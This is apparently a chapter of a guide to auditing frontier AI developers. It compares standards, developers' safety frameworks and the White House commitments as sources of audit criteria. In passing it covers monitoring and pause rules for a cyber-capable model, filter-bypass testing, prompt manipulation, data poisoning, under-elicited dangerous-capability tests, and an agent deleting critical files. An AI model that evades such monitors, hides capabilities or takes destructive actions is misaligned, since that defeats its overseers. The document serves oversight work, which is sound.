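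The AICPA is revising SOC 2 to account for AI. Umesh reports that an October 2026 draft adds points of focus (guidance that helps the accountant apply a criterion) on subjects such as model monitoring, prompt manipulation and the poisoning of training data. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, the day before the Illinois audit duty begins, and companies may adopt them early. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026), the AICPA is also consulting on how a company should describe its system in a SOC 2 report. The description matters for scope because readers learn from it what the accountant examined.

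### AI management: ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same management cycle to AI. The company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat risks, assess how its systems could affect individuals and society, and audit itself. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data, testing, monitoring and suppliers. The certification auditor typically collects the policy, risk register, impact assessments, test records and meeting minutes, and interviews the people responsible, but does not normally test the model.

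The standard is written for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, so a supermarket with a customer service chatbot can hold the same certificate as a company that trains frontier models.

#### A certified developer with a dangerous model

Suppose a developer holds a current ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers the development and release of all its models. Before releasing the newest model, its staff asked it 100 questions on handling dangerous pathogens. The company's limit for release was 40 correct answers, and the model gave 22. The company therefore rated biological misuse as low in its risk register, and a vice-president approved the release.

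Six months later, a frontier AI auditor's specialists ask the same questions but spend weeks on elicitation, giving the model search tools and several attempts at each question. The model now answers 71 correctly. The auditor had written one supplementary criterion in advance, which appears in the last row of the table.

| Criterion | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has a repeatable process for assessing AI risks | Written method; register entry on biological misuse | Met |
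| The developer has assessed the system's effects on people and society | Dated impact assessment | Met |
| The developer has tested the system against documented criteria | Test plan with the limit of 40; result of 22 | Met |
| Designated managers have accepted the remaining risk | The vice-president's signed approval | Met |
| The developer carries out internal audits and management reviews | Audit report; minutes | Met |
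| Supplementary: the model stays below 40 when testers try as hard as a realistic attacker would | The auditor's own test; result of 71 | Not met |

A developer can hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if its model is dangerous, because the standard requires the developer to test against limits it chooses itself.

A strict certification auditor could object to the first and third findings because the standard calls for a risk process designed to give valid results. A test that elicited less than a third of the correct answers the model could give looks invalid. But the auditor would have to know that a score of 71 was possible, and could learn this only by testing the model or employing someone who knows how much elicitation can change a score. Few certification visits leave time for that, because they have to cover an entire management system.

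Better testing by the developer might not have changed the outcome either. If its own staff had obtained 71, managers could have raised the limit, recorded that their safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable, and released the model. That could also conform to ISO/IEC 42001, since each organisation decides how much risk it will accept. It would have been a clear nonconformity if the developer had ignored its own limit and released the model without the required approval. Even then, it could usually keep the certificate by correcting the fault.

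The certificate still saves the frontier AI auditor some time. The developer already has a risk register, an owner for each risk and a signed release decision, so the auditor can go straight to asking whether the vice-president who signed it knew how little effort had gone into the test.

### The NIST framework and the European standards

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework has four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the system's context and risks, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers the decisions that follow. NIST does not certify that anyone follows the framework, so when a developer says it does, an auditor should check that claim against the developer's policies, test results and records of release decisions.

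One outcome under "measure" is closer to a substantive safety requirement than most of ISO/IEC 42001. It calls for the organisation to demonstrate before deployment that a system is safe and that the remaining risk does not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance. But NIST lets the organisation set that tolerance, so the developer in the example could meet this outcome by setting a higher one.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now carries a notice that a new version is in progress. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those deletions would hardly affect an audit of weapons risks or security, but the new version may change other wording, so an auditor should cite the framework by version number.

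NIST is also adapting its security guidance to AI. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* describes a preliminary draft that adds AI priorities to NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework without replacing any framework. The law firm thinks the document could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs. NIST has also been developing versions of its security control catalogue for use with AI systems. An auditor can borrow wording from drafts like these but should copy it into the audit criteria, because the drafts may change before the audit ends.

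A newer NIST programme measures models directly. Developers can submit a model for testing on data that NIST keeps out of every model's training set, and NIST publishes the results (American National Standards Institute [ANSI], 2026). An auditor could use such a score as evidence because the developer had no chance to prepare for the questions. However, the programme started with only three tasks, and an auditor can turn a score into a finding only when somebody has set a pass mark.

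European standards may eventually carry more legal weight. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. The Act allows for harmonised standards on general-purpose models, but the Commission's original request concerned high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those standards are relevant to a frontier developer mainly when it supplies such a system. For general-purpose models, the Code of Practice is the more useful source.

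The *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposed a specialist body that would regularly publish standards for testing general-purpose models. The standards would cover whether a test is valid, reproducible and usable elsewhere. The body would also identify evaluations for which a standard would not improve safety.

### SOC 2 paired with AIUC-1

In October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. Agents are systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, such as answering customers or writing and running code. The offering pairs a SOC 2 examination with certification against AIUC's standard, AIUC-1. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

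AIUC-1 adds tests of the agent itself. Schellman, an assurance firm that works with AIUC, lists the standard's six principles as security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. Schellman collects the audit evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. According to Sensiba, another firm that offers these audits, an accredited auditor must review the production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must then be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts.

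CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) reports that AIUC repeats the tests at least quarterly. This improves on yearly testing, since a company may change an agent many times in a year, but it falls short of what Brundage and colleagues recommend. They warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding. On a strictly quarterly schedule, an agent that passed in January and received a new underlying model in February would run untested until April.

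Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the pairing a promising step. Desai heads Schellman, which sells this kind of assurance, so her praise is weak evidence. Her warnings deserve more attention because they apply to her own trade. She says that if an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, customers may mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system. She also points out that the White House accord, under which developers promised to bring in outside auditors, does not define who is qualified to do the work or what independence requires.

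The certificates issued so far show how narrow the scope can be. KPMG, the accounting firm, names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other holders, all known for AI products rather than for training frontier models. KPMG's own certificate covers one agent, which interviews staff to record their expertise. A KPMG representative told CFO Dive that the certification is "evidence of rigor" but does not eliminate risk. A frontier developer could certify its coding agent in the same way. The certificate would give buyers useful information about data leaks and manipulated prompts, but it would not establish whether the underlying model could help somebody make a weapon.

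That gap exists partly because of who helps write the standard. KPMG describes a consortium of more than 250 security leaders from large companies who help shape AIUC-1. They buy agents and mainly want to know whether an agent will harm their business. A frontier AI audit also has to serve people who aren't the developer's customers.

### Standards for auditors and evaluators

Anyone who relies on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also needs to know whether the certifier was competent. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. General rules already bar a certifier from designing the management system it certifies, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules specific to AI, including on the competence of audit teams. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers. Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog* describes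 how Schellman obtained accreditation to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation doesn't make ISO/IEC 42001 itself more demanding, but a developer's auditor can ask whether the certifier is accredited and for what, and give less weight to a certificate from an unaccredited certifier.

AEF-1 applies to evaluations of models. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes as a network of independent evaluation organisations working in the public interest. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise its conditions for a credible evaluation:

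- The evaluator can put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally has access to its internal workings.
- It has enough computing power for exploratory and repeated tests.
- It has enough time for a thorough assessment.
- It controls the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.

AEF-1's disclosure rules also cover methods, so readers can judge both how the evaluator worked and how freely.

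An auditor can use these conditions to weigh the developer's evidence and to plan its own work. Suppose the developer cites a favourable report by outside testers, and the auditor finds that the testers had five days, could ask only questions the company had approved, and needed permission to publish. The report may be accurate, but it is weak evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability, so the auditor would have to test again or record "could not determine".

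Adan and colleagues note that AEF-1 assumes an evaluator with enough access to assess. They ask whether evaluators can get and keep that access. In their study of twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa, no team that designed its own tests but lacked control of the infrastructure was more than partly independent. The researchers coded the cases from documents, and the projects were very different from frontier AI audits. Still, an auditor that depends on a developer's computers and account credits is in a similar position, because it could lose access to next year's model if it writes a harsh report this year.

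A contract can reduce this danger. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the parties agree on access to systems, information and staff before a review begins, so that the developer cannot restrict access after a worrying finding. It acknowledges that nobody can foresee every kind of access an evaluator will need, and warns that a developer with too much control over the evaluator's notes could damage the work's credibility. An auditor could therefore add a clause requiring the developer to explain any refusal of access in writing, and could list the refusals in the report.

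Governments are working on the same questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives guidance for third-party evaluators on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) sought experts' views in June on how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be under the Code of Practice. An auditor who needs a rule before the Commission settles this has to take it from AEF-1 or write it into the contract.

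### Whether standards are too slow and too general

Brundage and colleagues worry that frontier AI auditing could turn into a checkbox exercise or lag behind the industry. The SOC 2 timetable supports the second worry, because the new criteria would apply about fourteen months after the October 2026 draft. A system can trail the state of the art by up to a year and still count as frontier, so a model could be at the frontier when the AICPA published the draft and no longer be there when accountants had to use the criteria. ISO normally reviews its standards only every five years.

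Much of what can go wrong at a frontier developer can also go wrong at other companies. A thief with a stolen password can copy the newest model's weights in the same way as a customer list, and a committee that keeps no minutes is a problem in any industry. Brundage and colleagues partly agree, arguing that risk arises from the interaction of digital systems, hardware and governance, and that testing a model in isolation cannot establish whether a company is safe.

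The reply seems right for routine security and governance. Rules on closing old accounts, separating duties and naming someone responsible for each risk do not go out of date when a new model appears, partly because they are general. The reply is less convincing for security against well-funded attackers, because ISO/IEC 27001 does not specify which attacker a company must be able to withstand. It fails almost completely for dangerous abilities, because none of the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001 limits what a model may be able to do.

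Writing standards faster would help only in part. Sensiba reports that AIUC updates AIUC-1 every quarter, which keeps it closer to current attacks, but two agents certified in the same year may have met different requirements. Another drawback is that a private company controls the text. Brundage and colleagues would prefer a non-profit body that oversees auditors, has its standards approved by government, and can innovate as fast as the private sector. It is doubtful that a body needing government approval could move that fast. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, is listed as an author of their paper, which does not imply that he agrees with every claim.

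For now, an auditor can reasonably take most routine security and governance criteria from the ISO standards and SOC 2, and accept a recent report as evidence on those criteria after checking its scope, dates and exceptions. The auditor should directly test the controls that protect the model weights, and will need another source for the limits on dangerous abilities.

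## Using the developer's own commitments

The developer's own safety framework is the most specific source for limits on dangerous abilities. It can name the ability the developer fears, the safeguard the developer will apply and the person who signs the decision. No standards committee knows a company's models well enough to write at that level of detail. However, using the framework means that the company under audit wrote the criteria it is judged against and can change them.

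Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, leaves much to the company's own judgment. Under the current version, 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic sets the thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The officer also interprets the policy. The same two people propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors.

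Outside review is limited. Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it kept its main procedural commitments, but the policy restricts that review to procedure, "not substantive outcomes". Anthropic also plans a deeper review, in which outsiders read its Risk Report with few or no redactions and publish their opinion of the reasoning. It must arrange one if the trust asks. Otherwise, it must do so only when the report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge the conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed that threshold.

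### The circularity objection

An audit that takes all its criteria from the developer's framework is circular. A favourable report would mean only that the developer kept the latest version of its own promises, as it interprets them. Those promises may be lenient, and a developer that fails to meet a strict one can return to compliance by changing it.

In an unusually candid disclosure in October 2024, Anthropic listed the times it had missed the letter of its first policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one field, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer that the policy required to allow for future growth in the model's scale. The new policy, published at the same time, extended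 the three-month interval to six months and replaced the buffer with informal estimates, so an auditor applying it would have found no fault on either point.

Anthropic had reasonable grounds for both changes. The short interval had made its staff rush testing, and its methods could not estimate the buffer with confidence. A numerical rule can be a bad one even if it is easy to audit. The company also exposed itself to criticism by being precise, since nobody could have noticed a three-day delay if the first policy had promised only "regular" evaluations.

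Despite this objection, an auditor can still use a framework to check whether the company does what it promised. Developers cite these promises to governments and customers, who have an interest in knowing whether the company keeps them, and a company can hardly call its own promise an unfair test. But to judge whether the company is doing enough, the auditor needs at least some criteria that the company did not write.

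### Three thresholds and the findings they allow

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set thresholds by describing a dangerous ability and promising stronger safeguards once a model has it. The table shows one such threshold from each company. The OpenAI entries combine the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* with the description of the threshold in its September 2026 post, *Path to Astra*. The Google DeepMind entries come from the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

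| Developer | Threshold | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Filters at least as robust as the company's first ones, controls on who may bypass them, continual attack testing and security controls | A public Risk Report every three to six months, with test results and a discussion of how well the safeguards work |
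| OpenAI | With the right tools and access, a model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, during development as well as before release | The recommendation of an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | A model gives people with low to medium resources enough help with a weapon of mass destruction to add to the expected harm on a severe scale | Stronger security and measures against misuse | A safety case that an internal governance body finds adequate before general release |

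An auditor could determine whether Anthropic has kept some of its promises. The Risk Report must cover a required list of topics, be published within a set maximum interval, and describe the company's models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. The promise about filters has a fixed point of comparison. But the policy also recommends that every developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation continuously but declines to guarantee it, so if it fell short, its forecast would be wrong without a promise being broken.

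OpenAI has already said that one of its models crossed the threshold. On 1 September 2026, it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" is harder for the auditor to apply because it could describe almost any set of safeguards.

OpenAI's blog post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) explains that the company has monitored every use of Astra with tools since 7 August, when it determined that the model might be at the Critical level. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An auditor can list the alarms, find when each team reached its conclusion, and check whether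 anyone paused the activity if 30 minutes passed without one.

OpenAI presents these rules as its current practice and plans to revise the *Preparedness Framework*, so the auditor has to establish whether the company regards them as commitments. The auditor also has to consider OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, which has its own risk tiers and procedure for changes. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, an OpenAI post from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but it describes full safety cases as something the company is building towards, which is a statement of intent. Before starting, an auditor should list every document that contains a promise and ask the company to confirm in writing which ones were in force and when.

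Google DeepMind's rule resembles the Illinois clause on reviews. An auditor can determine whether the governance body approved the safety case before release, but not whether the approval was justified, because "adequate" means whatever that body accepts.

### Rewriting a promise as a criterion

Anthropic's promise about filters is a good one to practise on because it is fairly firm but incomplete. The company promises to keep "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". These classifiers are separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The promise doesn't specify a measure of robustness or make clear which products must have the filters.

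A workable criterion would be: "From 1 July to 31 December, for all users of the company's public products except those with approved exemptions, the filters against chemical and biological weapons blocked at least as large a share of a fixed set of attacks as the original filters did." The evidence threshold would require the auditor to obtain an archived copy of the original filters and a dated log of every later change. The auditor's own specialists would run the same set of attacks, which the company had not seen, against the original filters and each major version used during the period.

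If the original filters let through 32 of 400 attacks and the weakest later version lets through 20, the developer has met the criterion. But if a product for business customers ran without the filters for a week in September, the developer has not met it. If the developer deleted the original filters, the auditor cannot make the comparison and should record "could not determine".

The rewritten criterion must not demand more than the promise did. A promise to keep a filter "at least as robust" as its first version is not a promise to block 99 percent of attacks, and an auditor who wants such a figure should take it from another source and name that source. The developer should see the auditor's interpretation before testing begins and be able to object to it, but not veto it. The auditor should also publish the raw numbers where that is safe, because attackers improve, and a filter could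 remain more robust than its first version while stopping fewer real attacks over time.

Sometimes the company sets most of the evidence criteria itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal from February 2026 to have, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for getting around its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic would judge this in a report comparing the two sets of findings. It marked the goal as completed on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run from April to September.

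The goal specifies an ability, a point of comparison, a date and a form of evidence, which is more than most promises in this field do. An auditor could ask experts to rate the severity of each weakness in both sets of findings without telling them which set it came from. The remaining defect is that Anthropic does not treat its roadmap goals as hard commitments. Missing one would have been a disappointment that the company had to report, and an auditor should describe it that way.

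#### When the wording allows no finding

The meaning of OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" has been disputed since the current framework appeared. OpenAI announced stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critical site AI Lab Watch judged the new version better than the old one but objected that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This objection matters more to an auditor than the announcement does, because a list of safeguards without a stated level of confidence doesn't define what counts as passing.

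The auditor should first look for the standard that the company's decision-makers used. For example, before a release, the Safety Advisory Group might have written that the risk would be low enough if skilled testers failed to produce a working attack in 200 hours. The auditor can then check the test records against that figure and disclose the figure. If the group wrote down no such standard, the auditor should report that the commitment's wording does not allow a finding and ask for a definition that will apply in the next period.

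The report should list commitments that nobody could test separately, with the developer's exact words beside them. They differ from criteria marked "could not determine", where only the evidence falls short, and they should not be counted as met. If a report listed 20 commitments as met and left out eight that nobody could test, the developer would look better than it should because its untestable commitments would be hidden.

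### When the company changes the promise

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, contained the best-known promise in any of these frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restates it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless the company has measures in place to keep the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) released on 24 February, no longer makes that promise unconditionally. The company now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations unless others do.

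Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose the ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will imminently have, a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, and its own protections are worse than theirs. Neither promise covers what may be the most likely case, a close race in which some competitors are careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider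 pausing in other circumstances too, but it has made no commitment to do so that an auditor could enforce.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the earlier policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate protections were not ready. GovAI worries that other companies will weaken their own frameworks in turn. It also points out that these frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. Where a law mainly requires a company to follow its own framework, weakening the framework also weakens the company's legal duty.

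Anthropic may be right about the effects of stopping when competitors don't. But for an auditor, the change replaced a duty that was hard to measure with one that depends on facts about competitors. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions hold. The new version also introduced the Risk Reports, so an auditor has more evidence about the risks than before but fewer limits to compare it with.

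A commitment can also move from one document to another. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its *Preparedness Framework*, saying it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harms. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, rejected this reasoning and argued that the company should act even if society also needs to. A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* had a risk tier for harmful manipulation. An auditor who read only the better-known *Preparedness Framework* would have wrongly reported that OpenAI had no commitment on the subject.

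The auditor should apply the version of the developer's policy that was in force when it made the decision under review. Otherwise, the developer could erase a breach by loosening the policy afterwards. The auditor shouldn't always apply the first version, because that would punish the developer for correcting mistakes, such as the rushed testing schedule. If the version in force is weaker than the one before it, the auditor should also state what the result would have been under the earlier version. The developer's right to revise its policy is separate from the rules for changing audit criteria during an engagement.

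The date on which a developer changed a commitment can matter a great deal. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, its protections for more dangerous models, to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. The previous text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. Anthropic explained that the relevant weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and much less from the few employees who might be able to steal a model. Eight days later, it activated the standard for a new model. An auditor examining that release would have to apply the narrower text, but readers would want to know how recently it had changed and whether the company could have met the older version.

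Frequent revisions make it laborious to apply the version of a policy that was in force at the time. According to the list of versions on Anthropic's website, an audit of the company's conduct from 1 January to 2 December 2026 would have to apply six versions of its policy, from 2.2 to 3.4. For a continuing duty, such as maintaining filters, the auditor has to divide the period at each date when the relevant wording changed. Most of the 2026 revisions were small, so a table of the changed clauses would remove much of the work.

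### How researchers scored the 2023 White House commitments

Companies have also made promises jointly. In July 2023, seven companies agreed with the White House to eight voluntary commitments on AI safety, security and trustworthiness. Eight more joined that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 on what they had published by the end of 2024. The scores are out of date because the companies have since released new models and policies, but the method is still one of the clearest examples of how to turn vague promises into criteria.

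The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the original text. They split the seventh commitment, on societal risks, into four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They gave each company a 1 or a 0 on each indicator, for a total of 480 judgements. They used only what the companies had published about themselves and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They collected the main documents by hand, used an AI search tool to look for more, and reviewed every link it returned. They released the search scripts and the sources so that others could check the scores.

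OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, with an average of 54 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, each with at least 60 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A 0 for those 11 companies meant that the search had found no sufficient public evidence. It does not show that they left their weights unguarded. As Wang and colleagues point out, the companies had mostly never promised to publish such evidence, and they may also have had security reasons for saying little. An auditor with access to a company's systems could replace many of these zeros with real findings, and should separate "not met" from "could not determine", which the binary score combines.

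Quoting the commitments verbatim kept the researchers from inventing duties but preserved their vagueness. To decide whether a company "empowers" its safety teams, an auditor would need the same kind of concrete evidence as for the senior staff in Illinois. The totals also need care because public reporting accounts for seven of the 30 indicators and the protection of weights for three. With equal weighting, a company could score 90 percent while publishing nothing about how it protects its weights.

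The scope of the commitments also varied. Companies that signed in July 2023 made commitments about models more powerful than any then on the market, while the September group's commitments covered models more powerful than each company's own best. A weaker developer in the September group might therefore have had duties for a model that the July text would not have covered. An auditor has to record the scope for each company before comparing results.

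Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, fit each company's role in the industry, and require companies to report publicly on what they did. The next White House agreement is a chance to see how far that advice was followed.

### The White House accord of September 2026

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord, which the White House released on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, did not sign this one. The four commitments cover an internal team that monitors and addresses risks, internal safety controls, outside auditors or evaluators who assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees the findings and the company's response. The accord is voluntary and originally had no dates.

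Stan reports that in December the companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs. By 31 December, each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

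An auditor could check most of these dates in an afternoon. A signed contract shows that a company has hired an auditor, and the auditor can see whether a roadmap was published by 31 December. The commitment on the committee meeting is weaker because a company only has to aim to hold one, so a company that tried and failed would still have kept it. The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by including dates and outside auditors, which those commitments lacked, along with any mechanism for monitoring whether anyone kept them.

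The scope of the audit is much less clear. The standards for the controls will be internal, so the circularity objection applies in full, because each company will write the minimum that its own auditor then checks. The auditors also have no deadline, so a company could hire one in December and still have no report a year later.

The order of the deadlines adds to the difficulty. A company may sign its auditor a month before the standards exist, although under the accountants' rules an auditor should judge the criteria suitable before accepting the work. A prudent auditor would first accept a short engagement to examine the draft standards, and agree to the audit itself only once the standards are specific enough to test. Similarly, if the board committee meets in January, the controls will have hardly any operating record, so the committee can review little more than their design.

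Desai adds that the accord does not address conflicts of interest. It would not prevent a firm that helped design a company's safety controls in November from auditing them in February. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before work begins, document how they manage conflicts, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review. Until the task force or the companies adopt such rules, each of the six auditors will have to negotiate them in its own contract with the company paying for the work.

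## Filling the gaps with industry practice and expert-written criteria

After drawing what criteria it can from law, standards and the developer's commitments, the auditor must identify which risks still lack a usable one. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues made a first check of this kind. They sorted the risks an audit should cover into four categories and looked for each one in the policies of leading developers, the California and New York laws, and the European Code of Practice.

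| Risk category | Example | Company policies | California and New York | European Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | A criminal uses a model for a cyberattack | Partly covered | Partly covered | Fully covered |
| Unintended behaviour | An agent permanently deletes critical files | Partly covered | Partly covered | Fully covered |
| Information security | Someone steals model weights or user data | Fully covered | Fully covered | Fully covered |
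| Social effects | A user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot | Partly covered | Not covered | Partly covered |

### Where the other sources fall short

Social effects have the least coverage. The state laws apply only to single catastrophic incidents, so they don't cover a chatbot that deepens depression in thousands of separate users. For the same reason, they cover only some kinds of misuse. They apply to an attack with a biological weapon but not to the spread of large numbers of fake intimate images.

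To check whether the four categories were broad enough, Brundage and colleagues reviewed the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The categories covered every case that involved a frontier system and very significant harm. This is good evidence about harms that become public, but weaker evidence about stolen weights or accidents inside a company, which outsiders may never hear about. The categories deliberately omit slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

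"Fully covered" means only that the text addresses the subject. The state laws get that rating for information security, although they mostly require a developer to describe its approach. The rating also looks generous for California, whose cybersecurity clause covers unreleased model weights, not user data. The auditor therefore needs to go through the subjects again and check whether any source contains a requirement for each one that two auditors would read the same way.

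Three serious gaps remain after that check. The Code requires good tests of dangerous abilities but leaves the auditor to define "state of the art". It names the kinds of attacker a company must withstand but doesn't specify their resources. And most of the sources barely cover what a model might do inside the company before release.

The auditor should redo the table for each developer, because one column for all company policies hides large differences between them. The table also goes out of date quickly. For example, OpenAI's tier for harmful manipulation is four months newer than the table.

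### What counts as best practice among a few firms

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they keep part of what they do secret. Sometimes they have good reason to, since a published description of a filter can help someone get around it.

The closest thing to a shared account of industry practice is *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It describes three jobs that members give to outsiders. Some outsiders check the developer's own tests, which the forum calls confirmation. Others use their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards, to see whether the developer's conclusions still hold. The rest provide the developer with expertise or extra staff. An auditor should ask which job an outside firm did before relying on its work, because a firm that designed the developer's test is not an independent check on it.

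The forum also describes the limits of each method. Rerunning a test may expose coding errors, biased scoring or a result that changes with small differences in the prompt, but it takes time and computing power, and the developer may be unable to share everything needed. A review of the method can show that a quiz on pathogens measures ordinary microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon, but it cannot catch a fault that appears only when the test runs. Assessors usually rerun only results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. An auditor could make this a rule, for example by requiring an outside rerun of every test result within ten points of the developer's threshold.

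The forum describes its report as covering "current and emerging practices rather than prescribed standards", so it would be wrong to call any of this an industry standard. The forum also notes that its members often differ in their approaches, and it excludes auditing and regulatory compliance from the report's scope.

Surveys of industry practice give an auditor grounds to ask why a developer lacks something most of its competitors have. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that company policies share, such as conditions for halting development and an intention to bring out a model's full abilities in testing. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) maps five safeguards: filtering the training data, further training after the main run, monitoring, access control, and evaluation before release. But a practice can be common without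 being good. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds no stable scientific consensus in the field, and argues that emerging practices are often at odds with established risk management or may even undermine it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on safety evaluations also acknowledges that the science of measuring AI safety is immature.

It seems reasonable to call a practice "best practice" when several developers follow it and there is evidence that it reduces risk. Without that evidence, "common practice" is more accurate.

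Confidentiality can make it awkward for an auditor to base criteria on the best practice it has seen. It may know from working for a developer's competitor that the competitor has a much better filter, but be obliged to keep this confidential. The auditor can sometimes write a criterion about the result, such as the share of attacks a filter must block, without describing the competitor's method. If even that figure would reveal confidential information, the auditor needs the competitor's permission to use it.

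The companies may soon define good practice more formally. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before release. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the White House accord as a path towards self-regulation and supports much of it. An industry body could write criteria quickly and would know the technology better than anyone else. But a practice that all its members found too expensive would probably never become best practice.

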